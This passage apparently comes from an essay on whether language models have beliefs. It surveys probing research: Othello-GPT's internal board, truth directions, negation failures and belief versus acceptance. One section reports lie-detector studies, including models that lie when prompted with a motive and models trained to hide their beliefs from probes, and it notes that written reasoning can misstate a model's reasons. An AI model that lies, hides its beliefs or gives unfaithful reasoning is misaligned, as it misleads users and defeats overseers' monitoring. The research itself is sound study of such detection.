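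Fodor's theory applies most directly to language agents, because they store their observations and plans in files as English sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these agents satisfy it and that "their language of thought is English". The sentences can be true or false, they affect what the agent does, and people can predict its actions from them much as they would predict a person's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that someone who defines belief by the mechanisms of human psychology may disagree. A sentence in a file affects nothing until the agent's neural network processes it, so a representationalist will also want to know what happens inside the network.

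### Information about a board

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, and argue that language models satisfy all of them. One is that the system's internal states carry information about the world. Fred Dretske's definition was strict. A state carries the information that P if, given suitable background conditions,

Pr(P | the state occurs) = 1

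Other philosophers require only that the state makes P more probable, as smoke does with fire.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model from a 2023 conference paper. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to know the current colour of each disc to know which moves are legal, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

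In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3". Its vocabulary was the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and it received no board, colours or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

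Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the state of the board by training a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify that square as black, white or empty from the network's activations alone. At the best layer, the probes misclassified 1.7% of squares. Always guessing "empty" would have misclassified about 47%.

These probes were small neural networks, so perhaps they recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from it. The untrained network helps test this, because its activations also depend on the moves. Similar probes got 26.2% of squares wrong there, so most of their success with the trained network must depend on what it had learned. The result also shows that the information condition is easy to meet to some degree, since even a network with random weights carries some information about the board.

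Simpler probes, which compute a single weighted sum, at first had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) got much better results by labelling the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. This brought the error below 10%, according to Yuan and Søgaard (2025) in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. A network that predicts moves for both players can use the same rule for each if it represents the board from the point of view of whoever is about to move. Researchers can therefore miss a representation by describing its content in the wrong terms.

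Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, because a representation can be wrong. Suppose dogs and blows to the head both cause the same mental state in someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the question of why that state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". If it means the latter, she makes no mistake when a blow causes it. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and a low probe error doesn't solve it.

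### Changing one square

Fodor also required representations to have causal powers. A successful probe doesn't show that the network itself uses the information about the board.

Li and colleagues tested this by gradually adjusting the activations until the probe classified one chosen square differently, for example E6 as black instead of white. Later layers could restore the original board from activations at earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the change at each remaining layer. They then compared the network's favoured moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors any illegal moves it included and any legal moves it left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 it would have averaged if the change had not affected its moves.

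The researchers also altered boards to create positions that no legal game could reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these positions, compared with 2.59 if nothing had changed. This is strong evidence that the network uses its inner board, because it can't have learned the right moves for these positions by seeing them in training.

Researchers have found similar effects in models of ordinary language. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple", and changing its representation of "these" from plural to singular should reverse this. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite research from 2025 that traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took between a question and its answer. The model combined separately stored facts to reach an answer, and the same internal features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. If that holds for "capital",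 a model may represent what "Paris is the capital of France" and its French translation have in common. Of the five conditions, causal efficacy has the best evidence.

### Reasoning with the representation

For Fodor, representations must also affect behaviour roughly as common sense expects beliefs and desires to. Someone who believes that the only bridge is closed should look for a ferry, and someone who believes that A is north of B should be ready to conclude that B is south of A. Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of this in research on "world models", inner representations of how things are and how they affect one another.

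To test whether Othello-GPT had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. When tested on ordinary games, including those that began with C5, the copy chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. They also measured how much each square mattered to a chosen move. For the network trained on random games, the important squares were nearly always the ones that made the move legal.

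Other models have learned general methods too. One small network learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. With more training it learned a method that amounts to adding angles around a circle, and got the new sums right. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by hidden processes. The networks received only the sequences, like someone who can see whether people are carrying umbrellas but can't see the weather. Their activations came to reflect the probability of each hidden state, given the sequence so far. This comes closer to credence than a representation of a square's colour does, because it includes uncertainty and changes with evidence.

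The evidence for ordinary reasoning is more mixed. Lin and colleagues found signs that Othello-GPT chooses its moves by combining thousands of narrow rules, each suited to particular positions, instead of a few general ones. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of model on Othello and found that, after training on enough random games, all of them chose a legal next move over 99.9% of the time. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of attempts failed. Vafa and colleagues found that models can do well on the usual tests of navigation even when their implicit maps of a city are incoherent.

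Language models have also shown a "reversal curse". A model that has learned from its training text that "A is B" may be unable to answer when asked who or what B is. This is an odd gap if the model is supposed to believe that A is B. But the model can usually infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its context window, so the gap doesn't mean that it can't represent "B is A". GPT-4o and similar models also failed on variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what other people know, but newer models reason much better, so those failures are weak evidence about them.

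Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that where models fail, their representations may exist but be extremely complicated and context-sensitive. They also allow that a system can satisfy the condition to varying degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of the conditions a little. This makes their conclusion easier to accept but less decisive, because nobody has said how closely a system's reasoning must resemble common sense for its states to count as representations.

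### Matching structure

According to structural theories, a representation must have the same structure as what it represents. On a map of France, Lyon appears between Paris and Marseille because it lies between them in reality. In a language model, the corresponding relations would be distances and directions among activations. Gurnee and Tegmark found such a pattern in Llama-2, a model trained on text, using simple probes that could place cities on a recognisable world map.

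Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3's grasp of direction with grids of zeros that contained a single 1. After a few examples labelled with northerly or easterly directions, the model could also label southerly and westerly positions. It adapted when they rotated the whole grid, so it wasn't just repeating familiar labels. Similarly, after seeing names for reds paired with the numbers computers use to display them, it could predict the numbers for blues.

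Yuan and Søgaard searched for a linear transformation that would map the activations of one of their Othello models onto another's, and found that the models had learned very similar features despite differing in design and size. This method avoids some of the problems with probes. However, models trained on the same games could also share the same shortcuts, so their similarity is less direct evidence that they represent the board than Li and colleagues' interventions are.

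A matching structure also isn't enough to determine what a representation is about. The distances between French cities are the same on a map and on its mirror image, and a pattern of dots with those distances could also represent stars. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this, and treat structure as one condition to combine with others.

### What training selects

The remaining condition concerns where a representation came from. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from evolution. Toads have a perceptual state that occurs when something small, dark and moving is in front of them. Ancestors with that state caught more flies, so natural selection preserved it. These theories can therefore explain error. If a child rolls a black bead past a toad and the toad responds as if to food, the state has failed to perform its function.

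Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model is similar to natural selection. Changes to the weights persist if they improve the model's predictions. Unlike mutations, these changes aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes no difference, since both processes make clear what a state is for.

One objection is that training selects only for predicting tokens. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) concludes that if models have any implicit beliefs, these are about the statistics of tokens in their training data. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can help a model predict text. A model that has learned some physics will better predict the next word of a physics textbook. Othello-GPT's inner board is a clear case, because tracking disc colours helps it predict legal moves.

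But one could still object that Othello-GPT only ever received lists of squares, so its inner board may represent a complicated property of those lists rather than discs on a board. The two always go together in its training data, so selection can't favour tracking one over the other. Toads raise the same problem, since philosophers disagree about whether a toad represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Language models plausibly meet the selection condition, but it leaves unclear exactly what they represent.

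### From representing a board to believing something

Even if Othello-GPT represents that E6 is white, it may not believe it. Someone can represent E6 as white because she believes it is, supposes it is while planning a move, or wants it to be. Fodor's definition requires the representation to be in the belief box, and Othello-GPT has little that could distinguish one attitude from another. Its training rewarded it for predicting legal moves, not for winning, so it has no obvious desires for the inner board to combine with. It uses the board only to predict legal moves, whereas a person who sees that E6 is white can mention it, regret it or bet on it.

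Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about disorganised behaviour in large language models applies to representationalism too. If a representation affects the answer to one prompt but not to a reworded version, it doesn't play the role of belief very well. They are hopeful that researchers can settle this, because researchers can inspect every activation in a language model, which is far from true of a human brain.

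Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, say researchers should look for an internal representation of truth, a way for the model to mark a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and to use that mark in deciding what to write. One reason to look inside the model is that the usual ways of finding out what people believe depend on paying them, and a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. For example, a person might announce a credence *x* in some claim and receive $1 − (1 − *x*)² if it is true and $1 − *x*² if it is false. Someone whose real credence is 0.75 can expect about 81 cents if she says so, but only 75 cents if she announces complete certainty.

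Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. **Accuracy** means the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, and a representation that was usually wrong couldn't do that. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect accuracy about everything. A fair test would include settled facts about cities, but not whether humans have free will.

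Some probes that seemed to detect truth have failed this standard on slightly different sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a method that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The method had evidently found one of the many properties that correlated with truth in the original sentences, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

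**Coherence** requires the marks to fit together. If a model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give the same mark to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". A representation that gave "seven is larger than two" a high credence and "two is smaller than or equal to seven" a low one would fail. The standard also covers sentences built with "and" and "or". In this respect, Othello-GPT's inner board is more like a map than a set of beliefs, because it has a state for each square, but the experiments found nothing that stands for "E6 is white or D3 is empty".

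Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Coherence isn't enough by itself, though, because the sentences that are true in a consistent novel also fit together.

**Uniformity** means that the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects. It appears to fail even within one subject. Research on truth probes has found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differs between positive and negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for researchers' convenience. If a model encoded truth differently for every topic, a probe trained on cities would not help reveal what the model believed about medicine. But it would be odd to deny that a person had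 beliefs just because her brain stored facts about faces differently from facts about numbers. A failure of uniformity is therefore a better reason to doubt that researchers have found a general representation of truth than to doubt that the model has beliefs.

**Use** requires the model to draw on the representation, as a believer would, when deciding what to write. Suppose someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to stay dry in the rain. A model that represents umbrellas as keeping people dry should recommend the umbrella. Researchers could then alter the activations so that the model represents this as false. If it now suggests the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. If it still recommends the umbrella because umbrellas keep people dry, the representation fails the standard, even if a probe can read it accurately.

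It is harder to test whether a model uses an inner representation of a belief than whether it uses one of an Othello board. Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can say which moves should change when E6 changes colour. But a model's beliefs only partly determine what it should write, because that also depends on what it is trying to do. A model playing a liar, for example, may write something it doesn't believe.

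### Whether people have inner tokens

All of this assumes that believing something involves a distinct inner state. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon questioned whether this is true of people. They argued that common sense treats beliefs as states that have meanings, cause behaviour and are "functionally discrete", a term used in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Suppose a man believes that it will rain and also that his umbrella would hide a stain on his coat. If he takes the umbrella, we assume that he may have done so only because he believes it will rain.

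In some neural networks, however, every connection helps to store many propositions at once. No part of the network holds just one proposition, and teaching the network a new fact changes weights throughout, so it seems senseless to ask which stored proposition caused a particular output. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as common sense conceives of them. The same reasoning would apply to language models, which also store what they learn across shared weights.

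In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel raises a related problem about which representations cause an action. When a woman goes to the fridge for a beer, she might be acting on a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there are bottles on the lower shelf, or that her guests left some of the beer they brought. If the possible contents differ in nine details with ten options each, there are a billion of them. Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a fact about exactly which ones caused her to get up.

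A representationalist can reply to Ramsey and colleagues that states can have separate effects without being stored in separate places. Othello-GPT's inner board is spread over lists of 512 numbers, and no single number holds the colour of E6. Li and colleagues could still change E6 alone, and the model's moves then fitted the new position. Fodor's view also supports this reply, because it requires tokens only for beliefs that are causing something. A network could store everything it knows across the same weights and still produce a distinct pattern of activations when one fact becomes relevant.

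This reply gives up part of Fodor's picture. He thought that whenever a complex representation is present, its parts must literally be present too, as the word "Paris" is in "Paris is large". In a network, the parts may have to be extracted by calculation. The philosopher Murat Aydede argues that this is just another physical form that a language of thought could take. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that one can build a network that represents that John loves Mary but can't represent that Mary loves John, so being a network doesn't explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other.

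A representationalist could answer Schwitzgebel by saying that the woman has one map-like representation of her fridge, which many different sentences describe. The representationalist would then not have to choose between a billion sentences, but the representation would be less like a belief in one particular proposition. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel says he would abandon his theory if scientists could point to the structure that a person has when she believes her daughter is at school. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that psychological evidence already supports the existence of such structures, and that a structure is a belief because of how people acquire, store and change it. On their view, a language model could have an inner state with the right meaning and still not believe anything, if it acquired and revised such states very differently from people.

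If human brains turned out to contain no such tokens, representationalists would have to either deny that people have beliefs or accept that belief doesn't require tokens. Almost everyone would find the second option easier to accept, and the absence of tokens in a language model would then no longer show that it has no beliefs.

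## Searching for beliefs in a model's activations

Chalmers proposes using researchers' complete access to a model's activations to find out what propositional attitudes it has. He calls this project propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system inspects the model and lists its attitudes as they change. While a model plays chess, for example, the log might show the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

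To show what a system believes, a log of its internal states has to record whole propositions and the system's attitude to each, not just which concepts are active. Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

Most experiments have looked for something simpler, using probes to separate the sentences a model represents as true from those it represents as false.

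### Building a truth probe

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth probe in their 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes their method. They trained small neural networks as probes on labelled statements about six topics. They used two models with 32 layers each, and tried activations from five layers between the middle and the end of each model.

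A probe trained only on statements about cities might learn something specific to cities. Azaria and Mitchell therefore trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the probes were right 71% of the time. When the researchers instead gave the models five examples and asked whether a statement was true, the answers were right only 53% of the time. The activations evidently contained information about truth that the answers didn't reflect.

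Later researchers mostly used simpler probes that look for a truth direction, meaning a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found one by subtracting averages:

*θ* = (average activations for true statements) − (average activations for false statements)

Suppose a layer has only two activations, where a real one has thousands. Two true statements produce (5, 3) and (3, 1), which average (4, 2). Two false ones produce (1, 4) and (1, 2), which average (1, 3). The truth direction is (4 − 1, 2 − 3) = (3, −1). To classify a new statement with activations (4, 1), one first subtracts the average of all four training statements, (2.5, 2.5), which leaves (1.5, −1.5). The score is

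3 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−1.5) = 6

This is above zero, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

The usual alternative, logistic regression, adjusts the direction until it separates the true training statements from the false ones as well as possible. If some other feature partly overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts the direction away from that feature. The resulting direction may then separate the statements well but differ from the direction along which the model represents truth.

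### Searching without labels

Both methods need statements that researchers have already labelled, so they help least where people don't know the answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is the right answer to a yes-or-no question. They paired questions such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" with each answer and recorded the model's activations for both versions.

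Their probe gives each version a number between 0 and 1, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many questions:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first part of the loss penalises inconsistency, since the two numbers should add up to 1. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, this part is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The second part penalises hedging by squaring the smaller number, which gives 0.2² = 0.04 and a total loss of 0.05. Without the second part, a probe could get a loss of 0 by always outputting 0.5 and 0.5, which is consistent but useless. The second part raises that probe's loss to 0.25. To answer the question, the researchers average *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁻, which gives 0.85 here, so the answer is "Yes".

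These outputs aren't the model's credences. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, but outputting 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the loss to 0.0001, however unsure the model is.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models weren't affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, which is what we would expect if the model still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

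Logical consistency turned out to be a weak guide to truth, however. A probe that outputs 1 for every "Yes" and 0 for every "No" has a loss of zero, whichever answers are correct. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting the average activations of the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied the same correction to plain statements paired with their negations, without success. At one layer, their probe averaged 0.99 on the plain statements and 0.01 on the negated ones. It had learned to detect the word "not", and was right 57% of the time.

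A better correction wouldn't remove the underlying difficulty. For any property, not only truth, the probability that a statement has it and the probability that it lacks it add up to 1. Being both true and widely believed is one such property. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the loss doesn't single out knowledge, and reports controlled experiments in which the method found other features instead. Methods that don't use logical consistency also did about as well. The method's good results may therefore depend less on logic than on truth happening to be a prominent difference between the two versions.

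### Why negation reversed the probes

Probes trained with labels also had trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model and tested them at three layers. At two of those layers, the probes classified only 37% of negated science statements correctly, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy to 60% at best.

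Marks and Tegmark suggest an explanation. A model may represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. Close association correlates with truth in plain statements about cities, but with falsehood in negated ones. For example, "Beijing is not in China" mentions two closely associated things and is false. A probe that has learned to detect association will therefore classify false negated statements as true and true ones as false.

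They tested this with the LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the medium-sized model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the largest model the direction was the same for both. In both models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy. It is hard to see what the two kinds of statement have in common apart from truth, or something very close to it.

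In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models represent truth along two directions. One is general and separates true from false in any sentence. The other is sensitive to polarity, which means that it separates plain statements correctly and negated ones in reverse. A probe trained only on plain statements picks up both. Suppose that in an early layer the general direction contributes 1 point to a statement's score and the polarity-sensitive direction contributes 4, and that in a middle layer it is the other way round:

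| Statement | Correct label | Early-layer score | Middle-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Paris is in Spain | false | −1 − 4 = −5 | −4 − 1 = −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | true | 1 − 4 = −3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Paris is not in France | false | −1 + 4 = 3 | −4 + 1 = −3 |

In the early layer, the probe gets both negated statements wrong. In the middle layer, it gets all four right.

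Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC close to 1 on other plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both.

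At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues had examined only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions are a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

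This makes the failure on negations less damaging than it first looked, because researchers may have been reading the activations too early. But other results of theirs count against a single truth direction. They asked the model to process statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did separate true from false on the longer lists, but along a different direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations also scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

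The truth direction also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Yet with the question included, a probe trained on one-step sums perfectly separated true from false statements about cities. Asking a model to judge correctness may lead it to represent correctness more generally. The models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent truth more uniformly.

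### Sentences unlike the training text

A person who believes that Paris is the capital of France will recognise the statement as true even if someone misspells "capital". In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the separation between true and false statements in a model's activations is equally robust. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, negated them, and put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*.

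Levinstein and Herrmann tested existing probes on new kinds of sentence, so when a probe failed, it was unclear whether the model's activations no longer encoded the sentence's truth or encoded it in a different way from the one the probe was trained to detect. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered sentences. If even these do badly, the information is either missing from the activations or in a form that such probes can't detect. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models.

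They used perplexity to measure how much a sentence differed from the training text. Perplexity is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens it processes. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 1/√(1/2 × 1/8) = 4. For one family of models with public training data, they confirmed that sentences with high perplexity contained phrases rarer in that data.

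Probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. The AUROC fell as the altered sentences became more unusual, as it did with other models and harder questions. It fell about as steeply on questions that the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test. Translation lowered the AUROC more than its effect on perplexity would suggest, which is some evidence against the idea that the model has one belief that it can express in either language.

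Negation, however, did not reduce the accuracy of the new neural-network probes. The model represented true and false negations differently, and the earlier probes had failed because they were never trained on negations.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is itself brittle, but larger models may have information that the neural-network probes miss. Those probes lost accuracy fastest on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters. Yet when the researchers asked Llama models whether each statement was true, the larger ones were slightly more robust to strange wording. The probes read the activations at the end of the sentence, and the information might be elsewhere.

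### What else a probe could be tracking

Even a probe that works on every topic could be tracking something other than truth, such as plausibility, since true sentences are often likely. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that wasn't about facts and ended in either a very likely word or an unlikely one. These probes did worse than chance on statements where likelihood doesn't match truth. For instance, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. Plausibility alone therefore can't explain how well the truth probes worked.

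Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't rule out that their probes track what is commonly believed rather than what is true, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. Mistaken labels make this problem worse. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that Azaria and Mitchell's data includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is in many textbooks but isn't clearly true. If it is labeled "true", a probe that tracks what textbooks contain will match the labels better than one that tracks the truth.

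Researchers can separate truth from popular opinion by including common misconceptions in a probe's dataset, but they can't separate it from their own opinions, because they write the labels. To show that the probe tracks truth rather than what they believe, they would need correctly labeled statements that they are wrong about.

A model may believe some false statements, and a perfect belief probe would classify those statements as true. When a probe's output differs from a statement's label, the probe may have failed or it may have correctly detected a mistaken belief, and the label can't show which.

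Researchers have tried to get around this by studying models whose statements differ from their beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions in the role of someone who rejects established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 answers and tested eight existing probes on them. Many failed, especially when they had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers given in the same role. That is the fair comparison, because a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting that the model is playing a conspiracy theorist. Bürger, who had proposed the two truth directions, co-wrote the paper.

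*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors: two probes, a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. The tests included 31 ordinary models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, that lied because a prompt gave them a motive. All four detectors worked better on the more capable of these models. The two probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on 13 other models that were trained to hide what they believed. Cooney checked the hidden beliefs by reading these models' written reasoning and confirming that the beliefs also affected other tasks.

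The judge still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest answers were weighted equally. But this is partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe that detects lies told on request may be detecting the request, or the effort of following it, and both may be absent when training has made the falsehood routine.

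### Whether the model uses the direction

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate with a story why a representation of truth counts as a model's belief only if the model uses it. An investor has an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market, so he predicts the opposite of whatever his uncle says. The investor's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle acts on his own forecasts when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe can compute the truth from activations that the model uses for something else.

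To test for use, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations. They showed LLaMA-2 two labelled examples and then a statement such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and recorded how much more probable the model made "TRUE" than "FALSE". Then they added the truth direction to the activations for the false statements and measured the difference again. They reported the effect as

(false statements after the change − false statements before) / (true statements − false statements before)

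Suppose the difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the change raises the average for false statements to 0.45. The effect is (0.45 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

The effect in the medium-sized model was 0.85 with the difference between averages, taken from plain and negated statements about cities. It was 0.33 with a direction from logistic regression on the same statements, although the two probes sorted the Spanish statements about equally well. Two directions can therefore be equally good for telling whether a statement is true while one has much more influence on what the model writes. This is good evidence that the difference between averages is close to something the model uses.

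A causal test can show that a direction affects the output, but not what the direction represents. A direction taken from the likely and unlikely text, which was poor at identifying truths, still had an effect of 0.70. The true Spanish statements are nearly always the more probable ones, so making a statement seem more plausible could be enough to change its label. Finding out what a direction represents requires cases in which truth and alternatives such as plausibility would have different effects.

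In these tests, the model also output only the word "TRUE" or "FALSE". Someone who believed that "silla" meant "neighbour" would be puzzled by an advertisement for a wooden *silla*, and would mistranslate a letter about one. A stronger test would be to add the truth direction for that one statement and check whether the model made the same mistakes.

### From truth scores to whole thoughts

Even a perfect truth probe would provide only a small part of Chalmers's log. Someone has to supply the sentences it tests, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to ask about. Chalmers sees some progress in work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, such as "Greg", and another to find countries, such as "Italy". A third probe detects which name goes with which country, and together the three probes can recover the proposition that Greg lives in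 Italy. This works for new combinations of names and countries, but only for the kinds of fact that the researchers prepared for.

Sparse autoencoders, which require less preparation, are networks that re-express a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified this feature, the model kept talking about the bridge. Chalmers notes that such features mostly correspond to concepts. A log of active features might include "Golden Gate Bridge" and "large" without showing whether the model took the bridge to be large. He also notes that other bridges could activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

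When a model writes out its reasoning, the sentences already express propositions and sometimes attitudes toward them. But experiments have found that written reasoning can misstate why a model gave an answer, and it probably leaves out much of what affects the answer.

Chalmers expects the project to take decades. He thinks it can proceed before philosophers agree on whether machines have minds, because researchers can log "generalized propositional attitudes", which include anything that works enough like a belief or a goal. By this definition even a thermostat has a goal, so a complete log still wouldn't show whether the model's belief-like states were beliefs.

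### Belief and acceptance

A log also has to record the right attitude, and Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals or probabilities. Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't even distinguish belief from acceptance, which is being prepared to act on a proposition. The man carrying a borrowed violin, for example, accepts that it will rain without believing it. But people accept most of the everyday propositions they believe, so a probe trained on the man's brain with statements such as "Paris is in France" would work equally well whether it had found what he believes or what he accepts.

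The four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief don't distinguish it from acceptance. What a person accepts is usually accurate, has to be fairly coherent, can concern any subject and guides what she does. The difference appears only when the stakes or the evidence change. To train a probe on that difference, researchers would need examples of a model accepting something without believing it. Friedman and Duede say that working out how to build such a dataset is itself a research task.

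Changing a state and seeing the model's answer change does little to distinguish belief from acceptance, because either would guide the answer. Interventions could do more if researchers also varied the context. They might tell a model that a certain mushroom is edible, then record its truth score for that statement in a quiz and again when a user is about to cook the mushroom. If the score drops although the evidence is the same, the state behaves like acceptance. If the score stays the same and the model merely adds a warning, the state behaves more like belief, with the caution coming from somewhere else. The researchers could then change the state directly and see whether the model's response changes in both contexts.

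Friedman and Duede raise another problem with recording activations in a single setting. If a model's beliefs were fragmented, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think people's are, a probe trained on bare statements would find at most the fragment that bare statements activate. The changes in direction that Poulis and colleagues found when they added a question to the prompt might reflect such fragments, or just a different task.

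For these reasons, Friedman and Duede want researchers to study behaviour first, across varied instructions, prompts, tools and conversations, and then look inside the model. They compare this with research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists had studied the fish's responses by applying signals across the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce much more localised signals, and that the broad ones resemble communication from other fish. They then tried localised signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

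This is a good argument about where to start, and Friedman and Duede accept that studying a model's internals can still produce important results. Behaviour has the opposite weakness, since the umbrella man's bets fitted two different credences equally well. Someone who could record and alter the states behind his bets might find that one state changed with the forecast and another with the price of a taxi.

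## Whether one belief explains a model's answers and choices

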